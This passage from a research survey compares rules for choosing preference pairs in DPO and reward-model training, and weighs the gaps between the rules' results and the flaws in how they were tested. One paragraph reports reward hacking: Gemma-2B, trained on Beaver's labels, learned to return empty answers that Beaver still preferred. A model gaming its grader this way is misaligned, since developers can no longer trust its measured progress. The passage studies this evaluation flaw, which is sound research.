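These results seem to conflict, but the studies measure the gap in different models. SHARP and the rule from Muldrew and colleagues both use the language model being trained. SHARP favours the smallest gaps and beat ordinary DPO, while Muldrew and colleagues' rule favours the largest gaps and mostly failed to beat random choice. DRTS, DeltaUCB and preference variance also favour large gaps, and they succeeded, but they use a separate reward model that predicts what the labeller will say.

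A separate reward model may predict a gap of 3 for a pair that is still tied under the language model, as every pair is at the start of DPO. If labellers prefer the first answer with probability π, the average gradient is (p − π)·g, or (½ − π)·g for a tie. If they prefer the first answer 55% of the time, then of 100 labels, 55 move the model one way and 45 move it back, a net effect of 10 labels. At 95%, the net effect is 90 labels. If the gap gradients have the same length, the pair with the clear winner therefore moves the model nine times as far on average.

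As the model learns to rank such a pair, p approaches π and the average gradient shrinks to zero. A large gap in the language model itself therefore usually means the model has already learned the ranking the label would provide, but it can also mean the model is confidently wrong.

If this explanation is right, the best pairs for DPO have a small gap in the language model and a large gap in the labellers' judgment. SHARP selects for the small gap, and ActiveUltraFeedback's large-gap rules select for the large one. The studies also differ in their models, prompts and labellers, so the explanation remains a conjecture. Researchers could test it by sorting pairs on both gaps and training a language model on each of the four combinations.

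The same reasoning partly supports the idea that pairs with small gaps are better for training a reward model and pairs with large gaps are better for training a language model. In the usual selection loop for a reward model, the same model chooses the pairs and learns from them, so a pair with a large predicted gap produces a small gradient. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, choosing the pairs with the largest gaps did worse than D-optimal design, which gives such pairs less weight. In ActiveUltraFeedback, by contrast, reward models trained on large-gap pairs did about as well as those trained on randomly chosen pairs, but the ensemble chose the pairs and a different reward model learned from them.

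A large predicted gap between two answers is a doubtful reason to buy an expert label. If the reward model already predicts which answer is better, the expert mostly confirms the prediction, and a cheaper labeller would probably have chosen the same answer. The pairs that need an expert include those where the expert sees a large gap but the reward model predicts a small one, such as a fluent medical answer with a dangerous error next to a clumsy but correct one. A rule that ranks pairs by predicted gap would leave such a pair until last.

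### Who supplied the labels and who judged the answers

| Study | Source of the labels | Judge of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Belakaria and colleagues | People, in existing datasets | GPT-4o |
| Lin and colleagues | A reward model trained on people's preferences | The same reward model |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | A reward model or a GPT-5 model | The same model |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Qwen3-235B | Public benchmarks |
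| Guo and colleagues | A reward model, or the existing labels in UltraFeedback | Two public benchmarks |

When the labeller is also the judge, a language model can score well by exploiting the labeller's mistakes. *Random Is Hard to Beat* reports that as Gemma-2B trained on labels from Beaver, its answers shrank from an average of 206 characters until, after 500 steps, it returned an empty answer to all 16 test prompts. Beaver still ranked its output above the starting model's more than 70% of the time. A selection rule that led the language model to exploit such mistakes sooner would look more efficient in this kind of test.

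This risk applies to Lin and colleagues' main results, because a single reward model supplied both the labels and the scores. ActiveUltraFeedback's results are less exposed to it, since its benchmarks did not use the labeller's scores, but its labels are a rough substitute for human judgment. Its labeller, Qwen3-235B, agreed with people 62.7% of the time in a check on AlpacaEval 2. Belakaria and colleagues' experiment is the closest of these to a developer's situation because it used human labels and a separate judge, but the rule they tested was uncertainty sampling under a different name.
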